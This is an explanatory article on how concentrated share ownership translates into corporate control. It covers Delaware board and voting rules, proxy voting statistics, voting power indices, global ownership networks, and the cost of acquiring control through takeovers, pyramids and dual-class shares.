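# How Concentrated Share Ownership Turns Trading Wealth into Corporate Control

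## What does owning shares let an investor decide?

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Its holder normally has a vote, receives part of whatever the company pays out to shareholders, and makes or loses money as the share price changes. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect the board of directors, the small group who run the company or supervise those who do. When a company's shares trade on a stock exchange, anyone with the money can buy them from anyone willing to sell, and the buyer gets the votes that come with them.

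An investor who has grown rich by trading can use the money to buy shares that carry votes. How much power this gives the investor over a company depends first on company law, which gives shareholders much narrower rights than the word "owner" suggests. In the United States, that law comes mostly from the states, and most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware.

### What the board decides

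The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts the business of every corporation under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's founding document provides otherwise. Each director must be a human being. The board sets strategy and hires and fires the chief executive, and the executives handle daily business. Open Casebook, an online library of law-school texts, notes that shareholders have no right to do any of this themselves, despite the common belief that they "own and run the business".

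An investor with 10% of the votes who wants a factory closed can ask the board to close it, but the board can refuse. An investor with 60% cannot order the closure either, but can usually bring it about by replacing the directors with people who favor it, though the new directors have legal duties of their own.

Those duties run to the corporation and to all its shareholders, including the ones who voted for somebody else. *The Delaware Way*, an outline published by the state, describes two of them, loyalty and care. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to put a private interest ahead of the company's, so a director who owes the seat to one investor may not run the company for that investor's private benefit. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and courts step in only for gross negligence. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess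 a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no conflicting interest and they act carefully and in good faith. A board that turns down an investor's plan therefore faces little risk from a lawsuit, and a shareholder who disagrees with an honest board is mostly left with voting or selling.

### What shareholders vote on

Director elections make up about 78% of the items that managements of large and mid-sized American companies put to a vote, according to Stewart's *US Proxy-Voting Trends*, a study for the research firm Morningstar. Shareholders seldom object to management's items, which received average support of 95.6% in 2025.

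Shareholders also vote on changes to the company itself, such as a merger, a sale of nearly all its assets, or an amendment to the charter (the founding document, which Delaware calls the certificate of incorporation). The board generally has to approve such a change first, so shareholders can block it but cannot initiate it. They also vote on moving the company's legal home. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) reports that Exxon Mobil and Dell Technologies both won votes in 2026 to move to Texas. Texas lets companies restrict who may submit shareholder proposals, so the shareholders who approved the moves may have given up some of their own rights.

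Other shareholder votes are only advisory. Companies ask shareholders to approve executive pay ("say on pay"), and Westcott found that average support was 91.4% in the first half of 2026, with fewer than 1% of plans failing. Shareholders can also submit proposals. They filed 714 for the 2026 season, but companies left 156 of these off the ballot and only 30 won a majority. Most such proposals are requests, which a board may lawfully ignore even when they pass. The security company CrowdStrike held an advisory vote asking shareholders to ratify its existing supermajority rules, which require more than a simple majority for certain decisions. Only 14.2% of the votes were in favor, but that result did not by itself change the rules.

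### How the votes are counted

The Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* requires a yearly meeting to elect directors, and if 13 months go by without one, any shareholder can ask a court to order one. Each share carries one vote unless the charter gives some shares more or fewer. The board picks a record date between 10 and 60 days before the meeting, and whoever holds shares on that date can vote them. Someone who sells a week later can still vote at that meeting, and the buyer has to wait for the next one.

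Almost all shareholders who vote do so by proxy, which means they authorize another person to cast their votes as instructed. Broadridge, which distributes ballots and collects votes for more than a thousand brokers and banks, reports in its *2026 Proxy Season Key Stats and Performance Ratings* that more than 96% of the shares voted that season were voted electronically. The meeting also needs a quorum, a minimum number of shares present or represented by proxy. Delaware's default is half the votes plus one, and a company can lower it to as little as a third.

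Delaware's default rule for electing directors is plurality, which means the candidates with the most votes fill the seats. If ten candidates run for ten seats, each needs only one vote to win, and shareholders who object can only withhold their votes. Nearly 66% of companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American stocks, now use some form of majority rule when nobody runs against the board's candidates, according to *Annual Meetings of Stockholders* (Stuhlmiller, Greco and Guarnera, 2026). Under that rule, a candidate needs more votes for than against. Yet a sitting director who loses stays on as a "holdover" unless the company has a resignation policy. In 2025, 473 of 22,797 directors received less than half the votes, according to Broadridge's *ProxyPulse*. Shareholders at several companies voted in 2026 on forcing such directors out within nine months, and support averaged 14.8%,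 according to Westcott.

Director elections have more force in a proxy contest, where a shareholder nominates rival candidates, because some candidates must lose. Holders of a majority of the shares can also remove directors before their terms end. Many companies weaken both powers by splitting the board into three classes and electing one class each year. Replacing a majority of the board then takes two annual meetings, and shareholders can remove a director early only for cause, unless the charter allows removal without cause.

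For other matters, the result can depend on which shares are counted in the total. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and the holders of 75 million take part. They cast 36 million votes for a proposal and 30 million against, and the holders of 9 million abstain. The proposal has 54.5% of the votes cast, so it passes if it needs a majority of those. Delaware's default for ordinary matters requires a majority of the shares present and entitled to vote, and the proposal fails with 48%. A merger requires by default a majority of all 100 million shares, so a share whose owner does nothing has the same effect as a vote against, and the proposal would be more than 14 million votes short.

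A great many owners do nothing. Broadridge found that individual investors voted only 28% of their shares in 2025, while institutions such as funds and pension plans voted 76.6% of theirs. Institutions also held 71% of the shares. Multiplying these out, institutions cast about 87% of the votes. (The average quorum in 2026 was higher than such turnout would suggest, at 84%, in part because brokers can count shares as present without instructions from their owners when the ballot includes a routine item.)

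### Whose vote it is

Most of the money behind those institutional votes belongs to other people. If a nurse invests $10,000 in a company's shares through a broker, she is legally their beneficial owner. The company's register shows an intermediary's name, but she gets the gains and losses and decides how to vote. According to *Shareholder Voting*, published by the SEC, the federal securities regulator, she fills in a voting instruction form and the broker casts her vote accordingly.

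Suppose the nurse instead puts the $10,000 into an index fund, which holds every company on a published list in fixed proportions. She owns a piece of the fund, and the fund owns the company shares, which a custodian bank keeps for it. She receives no voting form when one of those companies holds its meeting, because the fund has usually handed its voting to the asset manager that runs it. A small team at the manager decides how to vote, following a written policy and perhaps the recommendation of a proxy adviser, a firm that sells voting advice, and the vote is sent to the company electronically. If the company does badly, the nurse bears nearly all of the loss, while the manager earns a fee. Delaware law similarly gives the vote on shares held in trust to the trustee rather than the beneficiary.

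The fund manager may not vote as the saver would. The three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street (the "Big Three"), backed 98.7% of management's items and 7.5% of shareholder proposals in 2025, by Stewart's averages. A saver who dislikes that record can sell the fund. In some funds she can also choose how her portion of the votes is cast. Broadridge counted 8 such funds among its clients in the year to June 2023 and 374 two years later.

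"Beneficial owner" has a second meaning in the federal rules on disclosing large stakes, where it covers anyone with the power to vote or sell the shares. Under those rules, the manager is a beneficial owner and the nurse is not.

### Berle and Means on ownership without control

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means gave the classic account of the gap between those who invest in a company and those who control it. They wrote that the investor in a large corporation may become "merely recipient of the wages of capital", much as the factory system had turned independent craftsmen into wage laborers.

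The numbers behind the book appeared a year earlier in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931). Means split the old idea of ownership in two. Ownership in the narrow sense is an interest in the enterprise, a claim on its profits. Control is power over the enterprise, and in practice it belongs to whoever can choose all or most of the board. Means then sorted the 200 largest American nonfinancial corporations by who ultimately controlled them at the end of 1929.

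| Who controlled the company | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their combined wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Management, with no dominant owner | 44% | 58% |
| An owner using a legal device, such as a chain of holding companies | 21% | 22% |
| A shareholder with less than half the stock | 23% | 14% |
| A majority shareholder | 5% | 2% |
| An owner of nearly all the stock | 6% | 4% |

The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad owned about a third of one percent of the stock, and the twenty largest together owned 2.7%. A small shareholder could skip the vote or sign a proxy that let a committee picked by management vote for them. Most of those who voted signed the proxy, so managers with almost no shares could in effect choose their own successors.

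These percentages are rough estimates. Means had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies and called many of the other entries careful guesses. He drew the line between control by a minority shareholder and control by management at roughly 20% of the stock, and a different cutoff would move some companies from one category to the other. Later scholars have challenged the history more broadly, and *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2011) surveys that debate. The pattern also generalizes poorly to other countries. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999), a study of large firms in 27 wealthy economies, found that families or the state usually control them, except where the law protects shareholders very well.

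In the United States, voting power has partly concentrated again since 1929. Savers are as scattered as ever, but institutions now hold their votes. The Pennsylvania Railroad's managers could safely ignore all twenty of its largest shareholders, which is harder to do when a few asset managers hold a large part of a company's stock.

### Legal control, working control and influence

Means's categories suggest three degrees of power. An investor with more than half the votes has legal control, because nobody can outvote them in choosing the board. A chain of companies can give an investor this control with much less than half the capital. If an investor owns just over half of one company, which owns just over half of a second, which owns just over half of a third, the investor controls the third with little more than an eighth of its capital. The Van Sweringen brothers built such a chain, though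 some of its links were large minority stakes instead of majorities. By 1930, they controlled eight major railroads with assets of over $2 billion through an investment of less than $20 million.

An investor has working control when they hold a stake below half but can still decide who sits on the board, because enough other shareholders go along and no rival has a comparable block. This control can look secure for years and then depend on a single election. John D. Rockefeller Jr. had working control of Standard Oil of Indiana with 14.5% of the votes. When the chairman refused a request to resign, Rockefeller had to campaign publicly for control of the board, and he won in March 1929 with 59% of all the shares. Means doubted whether someone with less money and prestige could have won with the same stake.

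Influence is weaker than control. An investor who cannot choose the board still has influence if the company acts differently because of what that investor wants or might do. For example, a 2% shareholder has influence if the chief executive calls them before announcing a merger, but may have none over the company's next decision.

Legal definitions of control do not follow these three degrees. The SEC has defined control since 1948 as the power to direct a company's management and policies, by whatever means. J. Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2026) that many American statutes also presume control at some threshold between 5% and 25% of the votes. Delaware instead set a minimum in 2025, under which a person without a majority or a right to pick most of the board counts as a controlling stockholder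 only with at least a third of the votes and managerial authority as well. In *What History Tells Us About Non-Majority Control* (2026), Laster describes a Delaware court's earlier finding that Charles Guth, the president and chairman of Loft, controlled the company with about 11% of its stock, well below the new minimum.

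## How large a stake is enough to decide a vote?

John D. Rockefeller Jr. won control of Standard Oil of Indiana with 14.5% of the votes, yet a shareholder with 49% can have no more power than one with 2%. In *Shareholder Voting Power and Corporate Governance*, the economist Dennis Leech (2001) gives the example of a company whose three shareholders own 49%, 49% and 2%. None has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so all three are equally able to change a result.

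An investor's voting weight is the number of votes they hold. Their voting power is their ability to change the outcome, which also depends on how many votes each of the other shareholders has and how those shareholders vote.

### Counting the votes that matter

Game theorists measure voting power by how often one voter's choice decides the result. A voter is pivotal when their votes turn a losing side into a winning one. In Leech's example, the 2% holder is pivotal only when the two 49% holders vote on opposite sides.

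The Banzhaf index is the fraction of all possible yes-or-no splits among the other shareholders in which an investor's vote decides the outcome. It is also the probability that the investor decides the outcome if everyone else votes by tossing a coin. With n shareholders, the others can split in 2^(n−1) ways. If two shareholders hold 49% each and a third holds 2%, the 2% holder faces four possible splits and decides the outcome in two of them, so the index is 1/2. Each 49% holder also has an index of 1/2. Lionel Penrose proposed this measure in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. Some authors rescale the index so that all the shareholders' figures add up to 1, but the rescaled number is no longer a probability.

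The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, is instead based on the orders in which shareholders could join the yes side one at a time. In each ordering, the shareholder whose votes make the total large enough to pass the proposal is pivotal. An investor's index is the fraction of all orderings in which that investor is pivotal.

*De Facto Control* (Geronimo, 2017) gives an example in which the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices differ. Three shareholders have 50%, 49% and 1%, and a motion needs more than half the votes. It passes only if the 50% holder and at least one other shareholder support it. The Banzhaf indices are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The 50% holder is pivotal in four of the six possible orderings, those where someone else joins first, so the Shapley-Shubik indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. On both measures, the 49% holder has as much power as the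 1% holder.

### One large holder in an ocean of small ones

A large listed company usually has a few large shareholders and many thousands of small ones. In *Values of Large Games II*, Milnor and Shapley (1978) developed a theory of voting for this situation. They called the small shareholders an "ocean" to suggest their lack of order and cohesion.

Suppose one investor has a share w of the votes, with w below one half, and the ocean has the remaining 1 − w. Everyone joins the yes side in random order, so the investor is equally likely to arrive at any point in the sequence. If a fraction t of the ocean has joined by then, the yes side has t(1 − w) of the votes. The investor is pivotal if that total is still short of 1/2 but adding w is enough to reach it. The total must therefore lie between 1/2 − w and 1/2, a window of width w. Since the total is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to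 1 − w, it falls in the window with probability

w / (1 − w).

By this formula, 10% of the votes gives 11% of the power, 20% gives 25%, and one third gives 50%. Power grows faster than the stake and reaches 100% when the investor has half the votes.

The Banzhaf index gives a very different answer. Suppose an investor has 10% of the votes and 900 others have 0.1% each and vote by coin toss. On average, the others contribute 45 points of yes votes. Their choices largely cancel out, so the total usually stays close to this average, with a standard deviation of 15 holders (the square root of 900 × 1/4), or 1.5 points. If the investor votes yes, the motion passes whenever the others contribute more than 40 points. That threshold is 3.3 standard deviations below the average, so the investor gets their way about 99.96% of the time.

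John Cubbin and Leech proposed this last probability as a measure of shareholder power in 1983 and called it the degree of control. It runs from 50% to 100%, because an investor with no power still ends up on the winning side half the time by luck. The Banzhaf index is the probability P that an investor is pivotal. The investor always wins when pivotal and wins half of the other votes, so the degree of control is P + (1 − P)/2. A degree of control of 99.96% means that P is about 99.9%.

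Each small holder has almost no power. In a similar example from Leech, one shareholder has 30% and seventy have 1% each. The large holder has 30 times the votes of a small one but is pivotal about 7,000 times as often.

### Why the two answers differ so much

The 10% investor has 11% of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index and 99.9% on the Banzhaf index. The gap widens as the number of small shareholders grows. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of voting at the International Monetary Fund, considers a 20% holder among a growing number of small ones. The large holder's power approaches 25% on the Shapley-Shubik index and 100% on the Banzhaf index.

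The two indices differ because only the Banzhaf index assumes that the small holders vote independently, each as if tossing a separate coin. The Shapley-Shubik index is equivalent to drawing one probability of voting yes, anywhere between 0 and 100%, and applying it to every small holder. Yes votes from the 900 could then total anything from 0 to 90% of the shares, with each total about equally likely. The 10% investor decides the result only when that total is between 40% and 50%, which happens one time in nine.

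Real shareholders' votes fall somewhere between unrelated (a correlation of 0) and identical (a correlation of 1), because shareholders read the same news and many follow the same proxy adviser. Even a small correlation makes the investor much less likely to get their way. If the correlation between any two of the 900 holders is 0.01, the standard deviation of their yes vote rises from 1.5 percentage points to 4.7, and the investor gets their way about 85% of the time instead of 99.96%. With a correlation of 0.05, the investor gets their way about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by luck alone.

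Both indices also assume that small holders are as likely to favor a motion as to oppose it. In practice, small holders often lean heavily one way, and an investor with 10% of the votes loses if more than about 56% of the other votes go against them. Managements of American companies usually win votes on their own proposals so easily that a 10% holder who votes no seldom changes the result.

Leech accepts that the indices cannot predict a vote on which most shareholders already agree. He recommends them for decisions with no obvious right answer, such as a choice between two takeover bids paid partly in shares, or a dispute that a divided board has left to the shareholders. An index can help an investor estimate how much a stake would matter in a future vote on an unknown question, but for a specific upcoming vote, the investor needs to know what the other large holders think.

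### Low turnout and rival blocks

Low turnout helps a large holder who votes, at least when the outcome depends on the votes cast. If half of the 900 small holders don't vote, the investor's 10% of the shares becomes 18% of the votes. The investor can now win even if 61% of the other votes go against them, and their Shapley-Shubik index doubles to 22%.

A minority stake can carry a majority of the votes cast if turnout is low enough. If individual investors owned the rest of a company and voted 28% of their shares, their average in 2025, a holder of 22% would outvote all of them. If institutions owned the rest and voted at their average of 76.6%, the holder would need a little over 43%. Low turnout does not help a holder get a merger approved, because unvoted shares normally have the effect of votes against it.

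He and Wang (2021), in *The Origin of Corporate Control Power*, studied Chinese companies in which the largest shareholder held no more than half the shares. From 2000 to 2024, the shares present at meetings averaged between 85% and 95% of the combined stake of the ten largest holders. He and Wang infer that these ten effectively decide the votes among themselves. Their figures do not show who attended, but if their inference is right, the largest shareholder could outvote the other nine in about 65% of the companies in 2024.

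A rival block has the opposite effect. Suppose a second investor also has 10%, which leaves 800 small holders who each vote by coin toss. When the two large investors agree, they almost always win. When they disagree, their votes cancel out and the small holders decide. Each investor now gets their way 75% of the time and is pivotal only half the time.

Leech found the same pattern in the share registers of 444 large British companies from 1985 and 1986, none of which had a majority shareholder. The table shows four of these companies, with the unscaled Banzhaf index.

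| Company | Largest holder | Second largest | Shapley-Shubik index of the largest | Banzhaf index of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 28% | over 99% |
| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 25% | about 50% |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 45% | over 99% |
| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 36% | 86% |

The largest shareholders of Sun Life and Liberty had stakes of almost the same size. By the Banzhaf index, one was close to full control of its company, while another shareholder in the other's company had as much power as it did. The Shapley-Shubik index barely shows this difference.

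Large holders gain power by voting together because their combined block is bigger and the remaining votes are more scattered. When Leech treated the six largest holders of each company as a single voter, that voter had a power index above 99.99% in over three quarters of the companies, though the six owned a majority of the shares in only 30% of cases.

### Testing the indices

These calculations would be more useful if we knew which index describes real companies better. *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (Leech, 2002), a second paper on the same 444 companies, compared both indices with what practitioners believed about control. Berle and Means had put the threshold for working control at around 20%, and the London Stock Exchange's rules defined a controlling shareholder as one with 30%. A good index should therefore put the largest shareholder's power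 close to 100% nearly always when the stake is above 30%, often when it is between 20% and 30%, and almost never when it is below 15%.

The Shapley-Shubik index did badly on this test. In 19 companies the largest shareholder had more than 40% of the votes, and the index exceeded 95% in only two or three of them, depending on how Leech modeled the small holders. The Banzhaf index exceeded 95% in 18. For largest shareholders with 20% to 30% of the votes, the Banzhaf index ranged from about 16% to 100%, because some had large rivals and others had none. Leech rejected the Shapley-Shubik index for this purpose but not the Banzhaf index. He judged the indices mostly against expert opinion about which stakes confer control, so the test shows that the Banzhaf index matches that opinion but not whether the opinion is correct.

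The better index may also depend on what the investor wants. The Shapley-Shubik index comes from a theory about dividing a prize among the winners. That theory is a poor fit for a vote to replace a chief executive, since any gain in the company's value goes to all shareholders in proportion to their shares. It fits a takeover battle better, because bidders may pay extra for votes they need. Rydqvist (1987), in *The pricing of shares with different voting power*, tested the theory of oceanic games against the prices of shares that carried different numbers of votes. He found that even very small shareholders have some power when others compete for control.

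Prigge (2007), in *The Performance of Measures of Shareholder Influence*, used a more direct test than expert opinion. For listed German companies between 1997 and 2000, he counted how many members of the two boards had ties to each of the two largest shareholders. If an index measures power, it should help to predict these numbers. For the largest shareholder, the plain percentage of votes did as well as any index. When Prigge left out companies with a majority shareholder, every measure failed this test, including the plain percentage. An index would be most useful for the remaining companies, since it isn't needed to show that a shareholder with 60% of the votes can outvote one with 40%.

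### Adding up control across the world

An investor with stakes in thousands of companies might have a great deal of power in total without controlling any one of them. Glattfelder and Battiston (2009) studied 48 national stock markets in *Backbone of complex networks of corporations*. They found that individual companies in the United States and Britain tend to have many shareholders, but a few important shareholders appear in so many companies that control of the market as a whole is highly concentrated.

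The best-known attempt to measure this worldwide is *The network of global corporate control* (2011), by Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston of ETH Zurich. They picked out 43,060 transnational corporations from the 2007 version of Orbis, a commercial database. They then traced the owners of these corporations, the owners' owners, and every company in which the corporations held shares. The network had about 600,000 firms and people and a million ownership links.

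The researchers next calculated control from ownership. In their main model, a shareholder with more than 50% of a company has all the control over it and the others have none. Where nobody has a majority, their worked example divides control in proportion to the shares. They measured each corporation's value by its operating revenue and passed control up through chains of companies, so that whoever controls a parent also controls what the parent controls. Some firms own shares in each other, directly or through a circle of companies. This would cause the same control to be counted many times, so the researchers designed an algorithm to correct for it.

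"The Network of Global Corporate Control" reports that 737 shareholders, 0.6% of the total, had 80% of the control over the revenue of transnational corporations. A group of 147 firms, tightly linked by shareholdings in one another, had nearly 40%. Most of these were banks, insurers and other financial firms, and Barclays ranked first with about 4%. Under two other methods of calculating control from ownership, 763 and 648 shareholders had the same 80%.

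The main objection is that much of this "control" consists of shares that financial firms manage for their customers. Four of the top ten were the fund managers Capital Group, FMR (the parent of Fidelity), State Street and Vanguard. A manager with 4% of a thousand companies can get the same score as an investor who owns forty similar companies outright, but only the investor can choose any of the boards. The Depository Trust Company, in 39th place, holds shares in its own name on behalf of banks and brokers and does not decide how to vote them.

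Vitali and colleagues reply that they use "control" to mean how much corporate value a shareholder can influence, and that fund managers can exert influence in private talks as well as by voting. This is a reasonable defense of a weaker claim than the word "control" suggests. They also point out that only 49 of the 737 were mutual funds. But that count relies on a single industry code, and the database lists all four large fund managers under other codes, so the count greatly understates the problem.

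"The Network of Global Corporate Control" provides better evidence about who holds the votes than about who runs the companies. The paper states that no research has shown whether the 147 firms ever acted as a bloc.

### What people use instead

Power indices are more than 70 years old, but few people outside universities use them to judge who controls a company, partly because there are too many of them. Kurz (2018), in *The power of the largest player*, applies four published indices to the same small voting body. The largest member has 40%, 50%, 58% or 100% of the power, depending on the index. Leech thinks this kind of ambiguity has discredited the whole approach.

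Incomplete data are another obstacle. Crama and Leruth (2011) point out in *Power Indices and the Measurement of Control in Corporate Structures* that a power index depends on every shareholder's holdings, but disclosure rules usually cover only stakes above 3% or 5%. Researchers have to guess how the remaining shares are distributed and whether their owners vote.

Researchers mostly use simpler measures. Many earlier studies treated the largest shareholder as in control if its share of the votes exceeded a cutoff, which Crama and Leruth found ranged from 10% to 40%. By 2007, according to Prigge, most studies instead used the percentage of votes itself, which assumes that power is proportional to the stake. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, generally requires a majority for control and regards a stake between 10% and 50% as influence. Some researchers also account for rival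 shareholders. One rule that Prigge describes counts a holder of 25% as dominant only if all the other large blocks total less than 25%.

Geronimo wants the law to adopt the Banzhaf index. The Philippines limits foreign ownership in certain industries to a fixed percentage, and he argues that a foreigner can stay under the limit and still have far more power than it was meant to allow. In his example, the holder of 1% has an index of 25%, which would break a 20% limit. A practical drawback of his proposal is that investors can easily check a percentage before buying, but an index can change when another large shareholder buys or sells, so a legal stake could become illegal without its owner doing anything.

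## What does it cost to buy control of a company?

If a company has 100 million shares priced at $60 each, $6 billion in all, 20% of the votes would cost $1.2 billion at that price. An investor usually has to pay more, because heavy buying pushes the price up and shareholders who guess the buyer's purpose ask for more. But the investor may need much less than $1.2 billion of their own money, since there are several ways to hold more votes than one has paid for.

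### How buying moves the price

The rise in price that a buyer causes is called price impact. For large orders split into many small trades, it follows a square-root law, which Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, write as

impact = Y × σ × √(Q / V).

Here Q is the number of shares bought, V is the number that trade on a normal day, σ is the typical size of a daily price move, and Y is a constant close to 1. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) tested the law on every trading account in all the liquid stocks of the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. The exponent averaged 0.489, very close to the 0.5 of a square root, and Y averaged 0.84.

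Suppose 500,000 of the company's shares trade on a normal day and its price typically moves by 2%. Buying 50,000 shares, a tenth of a day's volume, then raises the price by about 0.5%. Buying a 5% stake of 5 million shares, a hundred times as many, raises it by only about ten times as much, 5.3%, to $63.20. The price climbs along a square-root curve during the buying, so the average increase the buyer pays per share is only two thirds of the final increase. The stake costs about $311 million, compared with $300 million at the starting price.

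The estimate for the 5% stake is rough. Bouchaud and colleagues say the law usually holds for orders up to about a tenth of a day's volume, and this stake is a hundred times larger. If the price instead rose in proportion to the number of shares bought, it would rise by 53%. Researchers still disagree about why the law holds, so theory doesn't settle how large an order it covers.

### Why small shareholders hold out

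Price impact is modest when sellers don't know who is buying or why, but larger once a buyer announces a plan. Suppose a buyer offers $80 for every share and would replace bad managers, raising the value of each share from $60 to $100. Both sides seem to gain $20 per share.

A shareholder with 200 shares knows that her decision won't affect whether the bid succeeds. If it succeeds without her, each share she kept will be worth $100, so selling for $80 would have cost her $20 a share. If it fails, she still has what she had before. So she does better by refusing. Every other small shareholder does too, and the bid fails. To succeed, the buyer must offer the full $100. The old shareholders then receive the whole $4 billion increase in value, and the buyer is left with the costs of the bid and of fixing the company.

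This is the free-rider problem, which Grossman and Hart (1980) set out in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*. They showed that a buyer may have no way to profit from improving a badly run company with scattered shareholders, so such a company is not necessarily the easy takeover target many people had thought it was.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that everyone can predict whether the bid will succeed. *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* shows that a lower bid can work when the outcome is uncertain. If the buyer promises to take every share offered, and a shareholder sees a 40% chance of success, a share she keeps is worth $76 on average (0.4 × $100 + 0.6 × $60), so she should accept $80. The second assumption is that no shareholder is large enough to make the bid fail by refusing, because a shareholder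 that large cannot free-ride on it.

Most buyers avoid the problem by negotiating with the board. A merger that the board and a majority of the votes approve binds every shareholder, so nobody can hold out. According to *M&A at a Glance* (2026), a monthly summary of deals by the law firm Paul, Weiss, only 11.6% of mergers involving American public companies in the year to July 2026 used a tender offer, an offer made directly to shareholders.

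A buyer who makes a tender offer can follow it with a "freeze-out" merger, which forces the remaining shareholders to sell. If they receive no more than the original offer, they gain nothing by waiting. Amihud, Sundaram and Kahan analyze a solution to the free-rider problem that closely resembles this American practice. Burkart and Lee (2019), in *Activism and Takeovers*, are less optimistic about freeze-outs because the bidder in their model has to raise the first offer to stop shareholders from keeping their shares and waiting for the freeze-out.

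### Buying a stake before the bid

A buyer who already owns some shares profits from the improvement in those, even after paying full value for the rest. Shleifer and Vishny (1986), in *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control*, therefore describe a large minority shareholder as a partial solution to the free-rider problem. If the buyer starts with a fraction a of the company, the profit is

a × (total improvement) − (cost of the bid and the changes).

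If the buyer spends $100 million and the company's value rises by $4 billion, the buyer breaks even with a starting stake of 2.5%. A 5% stake gains $200 million, or roughly $89 million after subtracting the $100 million in costs and about $11 million for price impact.

The extra shares needed for a majority add nothing to this profit, since the buyer pays their full future value. Burkart and Lee show that buying them can even reduce it. In their example, an investor owns 10% of a company whose shares are worthless under its present managers. The investor can spend 7 to make the company worth 100, or 20 to make it worth 200. An investor who wins control while keeping only 10% prefers the smaller project, which earns 10 − 7 = 3. A majority owner would choose the larger project because it would bring a greater gain. The other shareholders foresee this and refuse to sell for less than their share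 of 200. The majority buyer therefore gains only on the original 10%, and earns 20 − 20 = 0.

If shareholders knew what the buyer was planning, they would not sell the first 5% for $60 either. Kyle and Vila (1991), in *Noise Trading and Takeovers*, explain how the buyer can hide those plans. Many people trade for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects, such as needing cash for a house, and other traders cannot easily tell a future bidder's orders from theirs. In Kyle and Vila's model, this can make a costly takeover profitable even if the buyer starts with no shares. The unrelated trading encourages some costly takeovers that would not otherwise happen, but it also discourages some beneficial ones that would.

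Real investors do seem to hide their buying. Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015), in *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, studied the purchases that activist investors reported on Schedule 13D, the American disclosure form for stakes above 5%. Prices rose on the days when the activists bought, but the shares were also easier to trade than usual. The activists picked days with plenty of other trading, and they used limit orders, offering a set price and waiting for a seller to accept it. Investors must disclose their stake soon after it passes 5%, and the price often jumps when the filing appears, so the cheapest shares are usually those bought before then.

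### What buyers pay for control

According to Paul, Weiss, buyers of whole American companies paid a premium of 41.6% in the year to July 2026, measured against the share price just before the first public news of a deal. The firm put the premium at 48.9% in 2023, 38.3% in 2024 and 48.6% in 2025. For the $6 billion company, a 41.6% premium means a price of about $85 a share, or an extra $2.5 billion in total.

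Much of this money may have little to do with the value of control. A buyer may pay a premium because the two businesses are worth more together, because a rival is bidding, or because shareholders demand part of the expected improvement. Dyck and Zingales (2002), in *Private Benefits of Control*, tried to isolate what control itself is worth to its holder. Private benefits are gains that the controlling shareholder doesn't share with the others. Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control* gives the example of insiders at Russian oil companies who sold oil cheaply to other companies they owned.

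These benefits are hard to observe directly, because a controlling shareholder can usually take only what other shareholders cannot prove in court. Dyck and Zingales instead looked at private sales of controlling blocks of shares. They compared the price per share of the block with the market price after the sale was announced, which reflects what an ordinary share is worth under the new owner. When the Ofer brothers bought 53% of Israel Corporation in 1999, they paid 508 shekels a share, and the market price afterward was 363. The brothers paid a 40% premium on 53% of the shares, so control cost them about 21% of the value of all the company's shares.

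Control was worth an average of 14% of a company's equity across 412 such sales in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000. The later published version used 393 sales and found the same average. Country averages ranged from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. The value can be negative because control also has drawbacks, such as tying up a fortune in one company, and many of the Japanese companies were in financial trouble. The American average was 1.8%, or 3.5% after an adjustment for how the buyer and seller split the gains. At those rates, control of the $6 billion company would be worth between $108 million and $210 million, a small part of the $2.5 billion takeover premium.

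These averages are uncertain, because some countries had only a few sales and even the United States had only 47. They are also old, and when Nguyen and Liu (2011) repeated the analysis for 1999 to 2007 in *International private benefits of control*, they found that the value of control had fallen significantly. The method also measures what buyers paid, and control may be worth much more than that to someone who wants to change what a company does for reasons other than profit.

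### Pyramids and shares with extra votes

An investor can reduce the cost of control by getting other people to supply most of the money. One way is a pyramid, like the Van Sweringen brothers' chain of companies. Suppose the investor owns 51% of company A, which owns 51% of company B, which owns 51% of company C. The investor chooses A's board, which votes A's shares in B, and B's board votes B's shares in C.

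If C is worth $6 billion and the other two companies own nothing else, B's stake in C is worth $3.06 billion. A's stake in B is worth 51% of that, or $1.56 billion, and the investor's stake in A is worth $796 million. The investor has a 13.3% economic interest in C (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51) but can choose C's entire board. Outside shareholders at the three levels supply the other $5.2 billion.

The same arithmetic gives the investor less reason to run C well. If the investor takes $100 million out of C for private use, their own shares lose only $13.3 million in value. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* found that controlling shareholders in 27 economies typically had power well beyond their claim on the profits.

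Dual-class shares can give an owner most of a company's votes without most of its shares. One class might have ten votes per share and another only one. If the stronger class has k votes per share and the other has one, an owner who holds only the stronger class can have a majority with just over 1/(k + 1) of all the shares. With ten votes per share, that is about 9.1%. But the shares with extra votes usually belong to founders and their families, and in many companies they become ordinary shares when sold to an outsider. For an investor with new money, control of a dual-class company is therefore more often unavailable than cheap. Where both classes trade, American shares with extra votes normally cost only slightly more than the others, but the gap widens sharply during a fight for control.

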